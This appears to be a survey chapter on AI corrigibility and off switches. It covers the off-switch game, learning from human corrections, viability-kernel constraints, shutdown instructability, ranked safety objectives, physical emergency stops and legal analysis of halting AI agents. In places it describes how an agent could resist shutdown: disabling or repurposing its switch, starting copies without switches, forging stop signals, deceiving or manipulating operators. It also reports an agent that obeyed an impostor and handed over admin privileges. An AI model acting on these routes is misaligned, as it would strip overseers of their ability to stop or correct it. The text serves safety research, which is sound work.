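People usually stop a machine for a reason, so a stop command, unlike a gust of wind, is evidence that the machine was doing something wrong or was about to. An agent that aims to serve its operator but is unsure what the operator wants can benefit from keeping its off switch working.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a game between a robot and a human operator. The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U<sub>a</sub> to the operator. The operator knows this value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot tries to do as well as possible for the operator. It moves first and has three options.

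- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch. This yields U<sub>a</sub>.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The operator then either lets it go ahead, which yields U<sub>a</sub>, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the robot waits for an operator who never errs, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot should wait.

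The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of its other two options:

> Δ = E[π(U<sub>a</sub>)U<sub>a</sub>] − max{E[U<sub>a</sub>], 0},

where π(U<sub>a</sub>) is the probability that the operator lets an action of that value go ahead. In the example, Δ is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, so the robot would still wait if the delay cost anything less than 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the operator allows good actions and stops bad ones. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure of the +10 does slightly better by waiting, with 9.9 against 9.82.

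The result depends on a link between the operator's decision and the value of the action. If the operator pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a fraction of E[U<sub>a</sub>], which is never more than the robot could get from the better of acting immediately and switching itself off. A designer who models the operator as a chance event with a fixed probability therefore removes the robot's reason to wait.

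The robot's uncertainty is just as necessary. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring, because deferring can yield at most the +10 it would get by acting. If the operator might make a mistake, deferring has a lower expected value than acting.

### An operator who makes mistakes

Suppose the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

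> 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e.

Waiting is better than acting if e is below about 0.35, and worse if e is above that. At e = 0.5, the operator's choice is no better than a coin toss, and waiting yields 1.4. At e = 1, the operator always chooses wrongly, and waiting yields −3.2. A worst-case model sets e to 1 for every operator, however rarely the real one errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think an agent should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

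They also study an operator who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U<sub>a</sub> is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

> Δ = σ²E[π′(U<sub>a</sub>)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the operator's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and C is the event that the operator reverses what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because those reversals depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they were random. The robot therefore has most reason to defer when it is very uncertain and its operator is discerning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

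Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it bad at choosing what to propose, because it would have little information about what people want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

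Uncertainty also shrinks as the robot learns, so an operator who teaches it well weakens its reason to defer. Once the robot is 99% sure that its action is worth +10, it should wait only if the operator errs less than 0.8% of the time.

### Robots that learn from a push

Robotics has similarly changed how it treats physical contact. *Enabling Human-Robot Collaboration via Holistic Human Perception and Partner-Aware Control* (2020) describes a classical control law that cancels all outside forces on the robot. This protects the robot from knocks but also cancels a person's efforts to help. Under the more common *impedance control*, a robot arm gives way like a spring while someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path when they let go.

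Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people often push a robot because it is doing its task wrongly. In their model, the torques from the person's push add to those from the arm's motors, so the push enters the equation of motion just as a disturbance would. But the push also carries information about the robot's true objective, which the person knows and the robot does not. The objective consists of weights on features of the task, such as a cup's height above the table. After each push, the robot revises its estimate of the weights and replans the rest of the movement.

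Ten people tried this on an arm carrying a cup. The arm began with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. Each participant corrected both a learning robot and one with impedance control. The learning robot took less force and less time to correct, and its behaviour came closer to what the task required. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, although they found it no more predictable. Losey and colleagues had chosen the correct behaviour and demonstrated it beforehand, so the study did not test how well the robot learns people's own preferences.

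A push can also teach the robot something the person did not intend. Someone who presses the arm towards the table may accidentally tilt the cup, and the robot may infer that the cup should be tilted. In a second study, with 12 people, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that updated all its weights after each push with one that updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. The second robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction. It also learned the objective better when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting, but it learned the height less accurately when only the height was wrong.

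The timing of a correction is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They trained some models on the assumption that a person prefers the corrected movement to the one it replaced, and these were good at inferring the goal of the task. They trained others on the assumption that the person had found the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they stepped in. The best of these predicted the time left before an intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in one set of tests. A model that combined both kinds of information was good at inferring goals and predicting interventions, even for people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

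Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used their models' forecasts to control a robot. A robot could use them to improve its behaviour before anyone had to intervene, but a robot with an incentive to avoid being stopped could use them to disconnect its off switch in time.

### Which states a supervisor thinks safe

In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) apply viability theory to the operator's judgement. Their supervisor watches several robots and intervenes when one seems about to hit an obstacle. They model the supervisor as having a mental viability kernel, based on a belief about how the robots move, which may be wrong. Someone who underestimates how sharply a robot can turn will step in while it could still avoid the obstacle easily.

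To estimate this kernel, McPherson and colleagues assume various turning rates and compute a function V for each. V falls as a robot gets closer to an unavoidable collision. If the supervisor intervenes in states x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>p</sub>, the estimated threshold for stepping in is the average

> μ = (V(x<sub>1</sub>) + … + V(x<sub>p</sub>))/p.

(Here μ is a threshold, not the mean it denotes in the off-switch game.) The algorithm then selects the turning rate for which the values of V at the interventions vary least around their average.

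Twelve participants first drove a simulated vehicle for a minute, then showed where they would step in as it approached an obstacle. Finally, they supervised teams of vehicles that had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle. They could remove an obstacle before a crash, but lost points for doing so. The teams differed in how early they turned away from the obstacles they had detected. An intervention was needless if the vehicles nearby had already detected the obstacle.

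| Safe set that the vehicles used | Needless interventions per trial |
|---|---|
| Computed from the vehicles' true dynamics | 12.54 |
| Learned from the supervisor's interventions | 7.31 |
| Computed as if obstacles were twice their size | 4.68 |

The learned set led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the true one, but it did not differ significantly from the set with enlarged obstacles. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving obstacles more room rather than from fitting the behaviour to each supervisor. Participants did not report significantly more trust in vehicles that used the learned set.

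Interventions are more informative when the vehicle keeps to the supervisor's safe set. If the vehicle always turns away before leaving that set when it has detected an obstacle, then leaving the set means it has missed one, and the supervisor knows to step in. The vehicle gives up part of its own kernel to make this possible. A machine that treats its operator as a disturbance also gives up states, but it does so to prevent the operator from interfering with it.

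Stop commands can supply all the human feedback needed to build a warning system for a robot. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person ends a run when it becomes unsafe. A statistical method called conformal prediction then uses these stops to produce a warning system that is guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of the robot's future errors. A robot that blocked the stops would lose the data this guarantee depends on.

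### Information that the operator lacks

The off-switch game assumes that the operator knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code that may delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

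| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though both want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational.

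The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user which kind of code it has. The user then allows the code only in the two good cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Smaller improvements can make the assistant defer less often. In some of their examples, this happens when the user has more information, or when the assistant can send more messages but still too few to report everything.

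The operator must also be the agent's best source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source might disable its switch and consult that source before deciding what to do. Clark's argument treats overrides as a loss to the agent. Clark accepts that it fails for an agent that has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly models humans as the source of that goal, but adds that such an agent's deference depends on what other sources it has and how well calibrated its beliefs are.

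### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that small errors in communication can be enough to stop an agent from deferring. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% confident that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

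> 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob therefore stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. A noisy line could cause these errors, but so could lying or self-deception, which are harder to fix. An agent that is confident enough in its own plan will not defer, however small the error rate.

Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, as long as it did not have to obey. Neth uses this to distinguish learning from deferring, which are easy to confuse because they have the same result when the operator never errs. The example of the action worth +10 or −8 shows how they differ.

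| Operator's error rate | Act without asking | Wait and obey | Hear the answer, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | −3.2 | 6 |

An agent that is free to choose never does worse by listening. But once the operator's error rate passes about 0.35, the agent will go ahead even after the operator says no. In the last row, the operator is always wrong, which is as informative as always being right, so the agent does the opposite of what the operator says.

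Ignoring a fallible operator can be sensible if the agent's prior beliefs are sound. But the off-switch game appealed partly because designers would not have to specify the right goal, since the agent would defer to people anyway. Neth replies that if signals can be misleading, designers have to give the agent the right prior beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Some agents might prefer not to learn the operator's command. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should not be certain that it will update correctly. Neth also notes that some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.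 A viability guarantee depends only on the worst outcomes, and this also limits how the agent can use its operator's command.

### Requests to an agent with a hard constraint

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad uses the idea that commands carry information to answer theorems like Thornley's, in which an agent that prefers running to being off tries to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Similarly, Thorstad argues, the theorems describe the preferences of an agent that nobody has asked to stop.

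Thorstad adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request makes the agent think disaster is more likely if it carries on, which may be enough to make it prefer being off. Tampering with the shutdown button after a request also means defying someone, which may matter to an agent that cares about people's wishes even if it would be indifferent to tampering when nobody had asked it to stop. Thorstad accepts that advanced agents might badly misunderstand human preferences or not care about them, but says that anyone who relies on this has to argue for it.

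This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a prediction about all agents. However, the request has to arrive before the agent interferes with the button. A dog that always drops things when told may still prefer to find them when its owner is out of earshot. Whether an agent stays able to receive requests depends on how much it expects to gain from future ones. The robot in the first example would give up as much as 3.2 to keep an operator who never errs.

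Thorstad's point about beliefs has little effect on an agent bound by a viability guarantee. Such an agent may take only those actions that are safe in every situation consistent with what it has observed. A request may rule out some of these situations, but it cannot add new ones to the designer's model, so any action that was safe in all of them is still safe in those that remain. As information, a request can therefore add to the list of permitted actions but never remove from it. If the agent was permitted to keep working before the operator asked it to stop, it is still permitted to do so afterwards.

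If the operator might be wrong, a request to stop may not change the list of possible situations, because every situation that was possible before the request is still possible. An operator who errs 1% of the time has no more influence on the guarantee than one who errs half the time. People also need off switches for dangers that designers failed to foresee. A request to stop may be the first sign of such a danger, but an agent with a fixed model cannot treat it as a reason to consider situations outside that model.

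Information about people can still make a worst-case guarantee less restrictive. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, simulated a robot and a person reaching for objects on the same table. One version of the robot guarded against every movement the person could make. Another guarded only against movements to which a prediction model assigned a high enough probability, and included its current beliefs about the person in the state of the system. Over 1,000 trials, the second robot finished in 1.9 seconds on average with a collision rate of 1.9%, compared with 2.6 seconds and 1.4% for the first. The predictions changed which movements the robot had to guard against, but a collision still counted as failure. Similarly, predicting an operator's commands does not give a machine a reason to obey them.

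Thorstad's other point, that a request changes the options, can apply to such an agent if the designer treats requests as reference commands, so that continuing to run after a request to stop counts as failure. The agent would then have to stop even if the request gave it no new information about the world.

The information in a command matters more when the guarantee allows the machine more than one action. If K includes the off state, the guarantee allows the machine to leave its off switch connected, but a fixed task reward will often favour disconnecting it. A machine that is unsure what its operator wants, and expects the operator's decisions to be mostly right, has a reason to leave the switch connected. It loses that reason if it becomes too certain of its goal, given how often the operator errs.

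## Making the operator's power to stop the agent a constraint

A designer who prefers not to rely on the agent's uncertainty about its goal can reverse the original guarantee. The agent must then stay in states from which the operator can force a shutdown whatever the agent does.

### The operator's winning states

A designer can build this set up from the off states. Let A<sub>0</sub> contain only those. Each round adds the states from which some command is certain to lead into the set:

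> A<sub>k+1</sub> = A<sub>k</sub> ∪ {x : there is a command v such that, for every action u, g(x, u, v) is in A<sub>k</sub>}.

From any state in A<sub>k</sub>, the operator can stop the agent within k steps.

In the four-state example, the first round adds R, since a press there leads to Off whether the machine works or disconnects its switch. It does not add D, because a press has no effect there. The second round does not add P, because both actions there would have to lead to R, and "disconnect" leads to D. The procedure then ends, so R is the only running state from which the operator can force a shutdown.

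The machine now has to stay in R or Off. A press still counts as a disturbance, but "work" is safe because it leads to R without a press and to Off with one. "Disconnect" leads to D if nobody presses, which violates the constraint. The regulation map for R therefore contains only "work", so the machine can remain in R only by leaving its switch connected.

P and D lie outside the set, so the designer also needs a rule for getting into it. If the rule is to enter R as soon as possible, the machine must go to work when it is in P and reconnect its switch when it is in D.

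| Requirement | Actions allowed at P | Actions allowed at R | Actions allowed at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running whatever the operator does | disconnect | none, since R is outside the kernel | work |
| Be running or off | work, disconnect | work, disconnect | work, reconnect |
| Enter R and keep the operator able to stop the machine | work | work | reconnect |

This uses the same mathematics with the roles exchanged. The test that removed R from the agent's discriminating kernel now places it in the operator's set. In Cardaliaguet's game, every state belongs to either Victor or Ursula. The original guarantee confines the agent to Victor's states, and the reversed guarantee confines it to Ursula's.

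The designer has to use the discriminating kernel here because the operator cannot see what the machine is doing when pressing stop. The operator cannot force a shutdown in state B, where the machine can cancel a stop signal, even though B lies outside the guaranteed kernel. A designer who assumed that the operator could force a shutdown from every state outside the guaranteed kernel would wrongly count B as safe.

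The calculation also shows when a switch is too slow. If a shutdown takes one extra step, during which the machine can still disconnect its switch, no running state qualifies, not even R. Where stopping takes time for other reasons, the designer can add a deadline. In the magnet example, a robot that starts at 2.99 metres can delay being stopped for about 14 seconds. A deadline of 1.1 seconds would require keeping it within about 2 metres.

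### Corrigibility asks for more than a working switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that a corrigible agent must do at a minimum:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

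The reversed constraint is a narrow version of the last item, and the rule for returning to R provides the repair. Neither prevents deception, because a machine in R, where the switch still works, can falsely tell its operator that all is well.

Soares and colleagues also give five conditions for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. The function should give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, and no incentive to prevent or cause a press. The agent should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Within these limits, it should pursue its normal goal.

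A machine bound by the reversed constraint shuts down when the operator presses its switch, does not disable the switch, and is free to pursue its task in R. But it may still have a reason to talk the operator out of pressing the switch, or to get itself switched off. The constraint permits both because the operator can still press the switch.

Soares and colleagues show that utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being stopped, can accidentally give the agent an incentive to seek shutdown. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Its compensation after a press equals what it expects to get when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the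 coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a property that covers the human's judgement as well as the switch. In their model, an agent makes a decision, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then makes a second decision that may determine whether it shuts down. H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means the agent and any subagents have shut down. U is the outcome's value to the human, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

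- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the agent would shut down if someone made the request, even in cases where the human would not have made it.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, E[U] is lower than E[U<sub>S=0</sub>], the expected value if the agent shuts down.
- *Caution*: E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0, so shutting the agent down does not leave the human below the neutral level on average.

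Carey and Everitt prove that any such agent is beneficial, in the sense that E[U] ≥ 0. When running would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent carries it out. The agent therefore runs only when running is at least as good as shutting down, so it does no worse overall than if it always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

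Obedience is weaker than the reversed constraint in one respect. It concerns what the agent would do after a request, while the constraint requires that the operator could stop the agent whatever it did. Suppose the shutdown takes an extra step and the machine always lets it finish. The machine is obedient, but R is not one of the operator's winning states, because the machine could have disconnected its switch before the shutdown finished.

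*Shutdown alignment* requires an agent to shut down whenever the human would be better off if it did, whether or not anyone asks. Every shutdown-instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out whether the user really values the conversation, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It is shutdown aligned because it shuts down whenever the user would be better off. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 if it shut down.

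*Non-obstruction*, an idea that Carey and Everitt take from Alex Turner, deals with this kind of change of mind. A non-obstructive agent leaves the human at least as well off as a shutdown would, even if the human had different values and acted on them. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has this property, for every change that leaves the human as vigilant as before, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The manipulative chatbot lacks this property. Shutdown alignment needs less supervision, since the agent doesn't have to wait for an instruction, but it protects people only while the agent is right about what they want.

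An aligned agent must ensure that the human is vigilant and follow the shutdown requests it receives if it is cautious, does not always shut down, controls whether it shuts down and remains unsure of the human's values. As in the off-switch game, this uncertainty gives the agent its reason to defer.

To build a shutdown-instructable agent, Carey and Everitt propose choosing the policy with the highest task reward among those that satisfy all three conditions. The proof that this works is immediate, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. But obedience requires only a definition of shutdown, so it is the easiest condition to turn into a constraint.

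### Ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority, to avoid relying on the human's utility function.

1. *Deference*: the agent earns +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: it loses the difference between two probabilities that the switch works, one predicted after its move and one predicted if it does nothing.
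3. *Truthfulness*: it earns +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: it loses up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be met, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. *Task*: it earns the ordinary reward for its work, which lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α<sub>1</sub> > α<sub>2</sub> > α<sub>3</sub> > α<sub>4</sub> > α<sub>5</sub> > 0 that also satisfy

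> α<sub>1</sub> > α<sub>3</sub> + ½α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>
>
> α<sub>3</sub> > ½α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>
>
> α<sub>4</sub> > (2B/c)α<sub>5</sub>,

where c is the smallest non-zero penalty for a lack of caution. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Without a smallest penalty, the task reward could always outweigh a slight enough side effect. Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to multiples of a fixed amount.

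The main theorem concerns one round of Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game. Every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. This holds however irrational the human is, whereas deference in the original off-switch game depends on how rational the human is. In the partially observable game, the agent can disable the switch only by acting without asking, so deference already protects the switch and the switch-access objective adds little.

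Two further theorems allow for errors in the learned objectives and in planning. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most a constant times the combined size of these errors. With the weights above, the constant is about 11. Guaranteeing a probability below 1% then requires a combined error of less than about 0.0009, which is very small given that the deference term alone ranges from −34 to 34. Larger weights would widen the safety margins but also magnify any error in the learned objectives.

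The theorem for several rounds rests on a much stronger assumption than its statement suggests. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. Each safety margin must exceed

> 2(α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>)γ/(1 − γ).

The margin for caution is always less than α<sub>4</sub>, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α<sub>4</sub>, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that discounts the future so steeply has little reason to resist shutdown, so the theorem does not cover the patient agents that worry Thornley.

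### An operator who does not notice

The reversed constraint guarantees that the operator can stop the machine, but not that the operator will. If a fault in R does one unit of harm per step, and the operator has a 5% chance of noticing it at each step, the fault does 20 units of harm on average by the time the operator notices it. The kernel does not depend on this chance, so it would be the same even if the operator never looked for faults.

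People often fail to use a stop even when it is in front of them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the death of a man caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Pilots must break off a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

Carey and Everitt include vigilance in their definition, so the agent must keep the human informed. Nayebi assumes vigilance when proving that the ranked objectives benefit people, and shows that without it a corrigible agent can do net harm. A designer could add the operator's view of the machine to the state and forbid actions that block that view, but no constraint on the machine can make someone pay attention. The alternative is to make inattention safe by requiring the machine to get fresh approval to continue.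 It will then stop if its operator falls asleep, but also whenever the operator is merely busy.

### An agent that is too useful to stop

Suppose an agent runs a city's water supply, and shutting the agent down would do the residents 100 units of harm. An operator who weighs the options correctly will leave it running as long as it is expected to do less harm than that. The agent can therefore do a great deal of damage even when the switch works and the operator is vigilant. Non-obstruction permits this too, because it compares running the agent only with shutting it down.

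Caution closes the gap by requiring that a shutdown leave people no worse off than the neutral level. In kernel terms, the designer can restrict the off states to those in which a backup keeps the water flowing, then recompute the operator's winning states. The agent may then no longer make the backup useless, for example by letting it fall into disrepair. If there is no backup, the winning states may include no running states, and the city would have to build a backup before switching the agent on.

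### Copies and subagents

A machine could keep its own switch connected and start a copy that has none. Whether the constraint forbids this depends on how Off is defined. If Off requires only that the original has stopped, the constraint allows the copy. If Off requires that nothing the machine has started is still running, starting the copy takes the machine out of the operator's winning states, so the constraint forbids it.

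Carey and Everitt include subagents in their definition of shutdown, and Nayebi requires every new agent to inherit the same five objectives. Without such a rule, an agent with utility indifference has no more reason to give its subagents a working switch than to maintain its own. In an example from Soares and colleagues, such an agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site but will not make even a slight extra effort to have the machinery obey shutdown commands.

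The broader definition has its own difficulties, because it raises questions that a designer has to answer before computing anything. Soares and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent that has started constructing a building should halt the machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days to dismantle the structure.

### A switch that the model describes wrongly

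Suppose the cable to the switch has broken, but the machine's model places it in R. The machine keeps working and satisfies the constraint according to its model, but the operator cannot stop it. If the designer treats a hidden break as always possible, the machine needs an action that is right in both R and D. "Reconnect" would be such an action if it were harmless on a working switch, but to meet a strict guarantee the machine would have to spend every step checking its cable and would never do its task. In practice, the designer has to rely on regular tests and accept some risk between them.

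Nayebi's switch-access objective discourages the agent from repairing a broken switch, because it penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, including an increase. At D, reconnecting raises that probability from 0 to 1 and incurs the full penalty, while proposing to carry on working incurs none. The agent would therefore leave the switch broken. The designer could change the formula to penalise only decreases, but the agent would still need a further incentive to make repairs.

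Modelling errors matter more when the agent has a reason to exploit them. If the task reward favours running without a switch, the agent will take any route to that result that the model does not rule out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an agent might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button. A model in which only the action "disconnect" affects the switch would leave out this possibility.

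Soares and colleagues object to the whole approach for this reason. They consider it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, and compare adding penalties to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer an agent that never has an incentive to resist, but nobody has yet found a general way to remove that incentive. Their objection is a good one when the agent can find actions its designers have not thought of, but it is weaker for a simple machine whose every action the designer can list.

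### An intruder with the same power

The constraint ensures that a command takes effect, no matter who sends it. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. The same obedience would have been desirable if the operator had given the commands.

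The system cannot always tell intruders from operators, but its designer can limit what an intruder gains. If a shutdown does little harm, anyone can be allowed to press the stop button, as on an escalator, because the worst result is a needless stop. The power to redirect the agent or change its goals is far more dangerous and needs stronger checks. It also gives the agent a reason to influence even the legitimate operator. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent which accepts changes to its goal has an incentive to manipulate people into making dangerous ones.

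An intruder might also rewrite the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. A program can feasibly check a limited number of future steps, so regular inspections are more suitable than a permanent certificate.

### Stops outside the agent's reach

Most of these difficulties come from asking the agent to protect the stop switch. Current guidance for developers recommends instead putting the switch where the agent cannot affect it.

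If the four-state machine cannot disconnect its switch, "work" is the only action at P and R. The operator's winning states then include both P and R, since work at P leads to R. No action leads from either state to D, so the machine stays within the operator's power under any controller, even a badly trained one. Without premise 4 of the original argument, the designer need not know the agent's objective or whether the agent has learned the constraint.

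Engineers have long built machines this way. The emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, which Perez quotes, requires a stop that a person can start with a single action and that overrides all other functions. In kernel terms, the state after a press must not depend on what the agent does. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes an immediate power cut from a controlled stop followed by a power cut. The controlled stop is safer for a drone or a chemical reactor, but it again gives the agent time to interfere. Something other than the agent should therefore manage the controlled stop, and the power should go off at the end regardless.

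Automatic shutdown systems in process plants, which the standard IEC 61511 covers, commonly bring the plant to a safe state if they lose power or signal. If the four-state machine had a switch like this, "disconnect" would lead to Off. An agent with a strong incentive to keep running would then have a reason to protect the cable, but also a reason to forge the signal.

The designer must now make an assumption about the agent's abilities instead of its objective, namely that nothing the agent can do will prevent the stop command from taking effect. This assumption has to cover every action the agent could take in the real world, including those missing from the designer's table. An agent that never touches its switch might persuade a technician to remove the switch, or start a copy of itself on a rented server. Stop systems that run on software also have weaknesses. Perez relates that in 2017,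 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

The assumption can also become false without any change to the switch. A barrier that holds against one version of an agent may fail against a more capable successor, so the developer has to retest it with each new version. Keeping the reversed constraint as well gives some protection if the barrier fails, provided the agent has learned the constraint correctly.

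### Who holds the power to stop

The mathematics treats the operator as a single player, but Perez's legal analysis finds that several parties usually share that role for AI agents that work through online tools and services. It identifies six places where someone could halt such a system.

| Where the halt acts | Who typically controls it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model's output | Model provider | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
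| Access to tools and services | Firm deploying the agent | The agent's program may try another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deploying firm or cloud operator | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with some requests already sent |
| The computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run |
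| The power supply | Utility or data centre | A power cut may destroy records and does not undo outside effects |

No single halt is sure to stop everything. If each firm controls only one or two of these places, each may have no winning states on its own, even though all of them together could force a shutdown. A designer who computes the kernel for a combined operator must assume that the firms will act together and quickly.

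The law does little to require that AI systems can be stopped. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for halting a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a safe halt, but gives no public authority the power to use it.

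Perez also analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Perez judged that a stop was possible but did not happen in 632 cases, and that legal authority was missing in 506 of these. For physical harms and autonomous agents, technical capacity was more often missing. The database records things that went wrong, so it probably leaves out many successful stops. The legal share also depends heavily on how Perez classified harms such as deepfakes.

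Perez proposes that the law should require whoever controls each of these places to maintain a working way to stop the agent, and should give public authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure. Perez also proposes backup channels and plans for repairing harm, in case a stop fails or comes too late. Even a complete halt cannot recall a payment or message the agent has already sent, so the operator needs a chance to intervene before the agent takes an irreversible action.

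## How trained agents respond to overrides and shutdown

A kernel calculation shows which actions a machine may take if it has to meet a guarantee. Most learning machines have no such guarantee, and their developers train them with rewards. Whether these machines learn to resist an operator depends on how the training accounts for the operator's interventions.

### When the agent carries out a different action

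An operator can override a robot without switching it off, for example by holding its arm still or steering it away from a ledge. The robot then carries out a different action from the one it chose. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study how this affects agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error.

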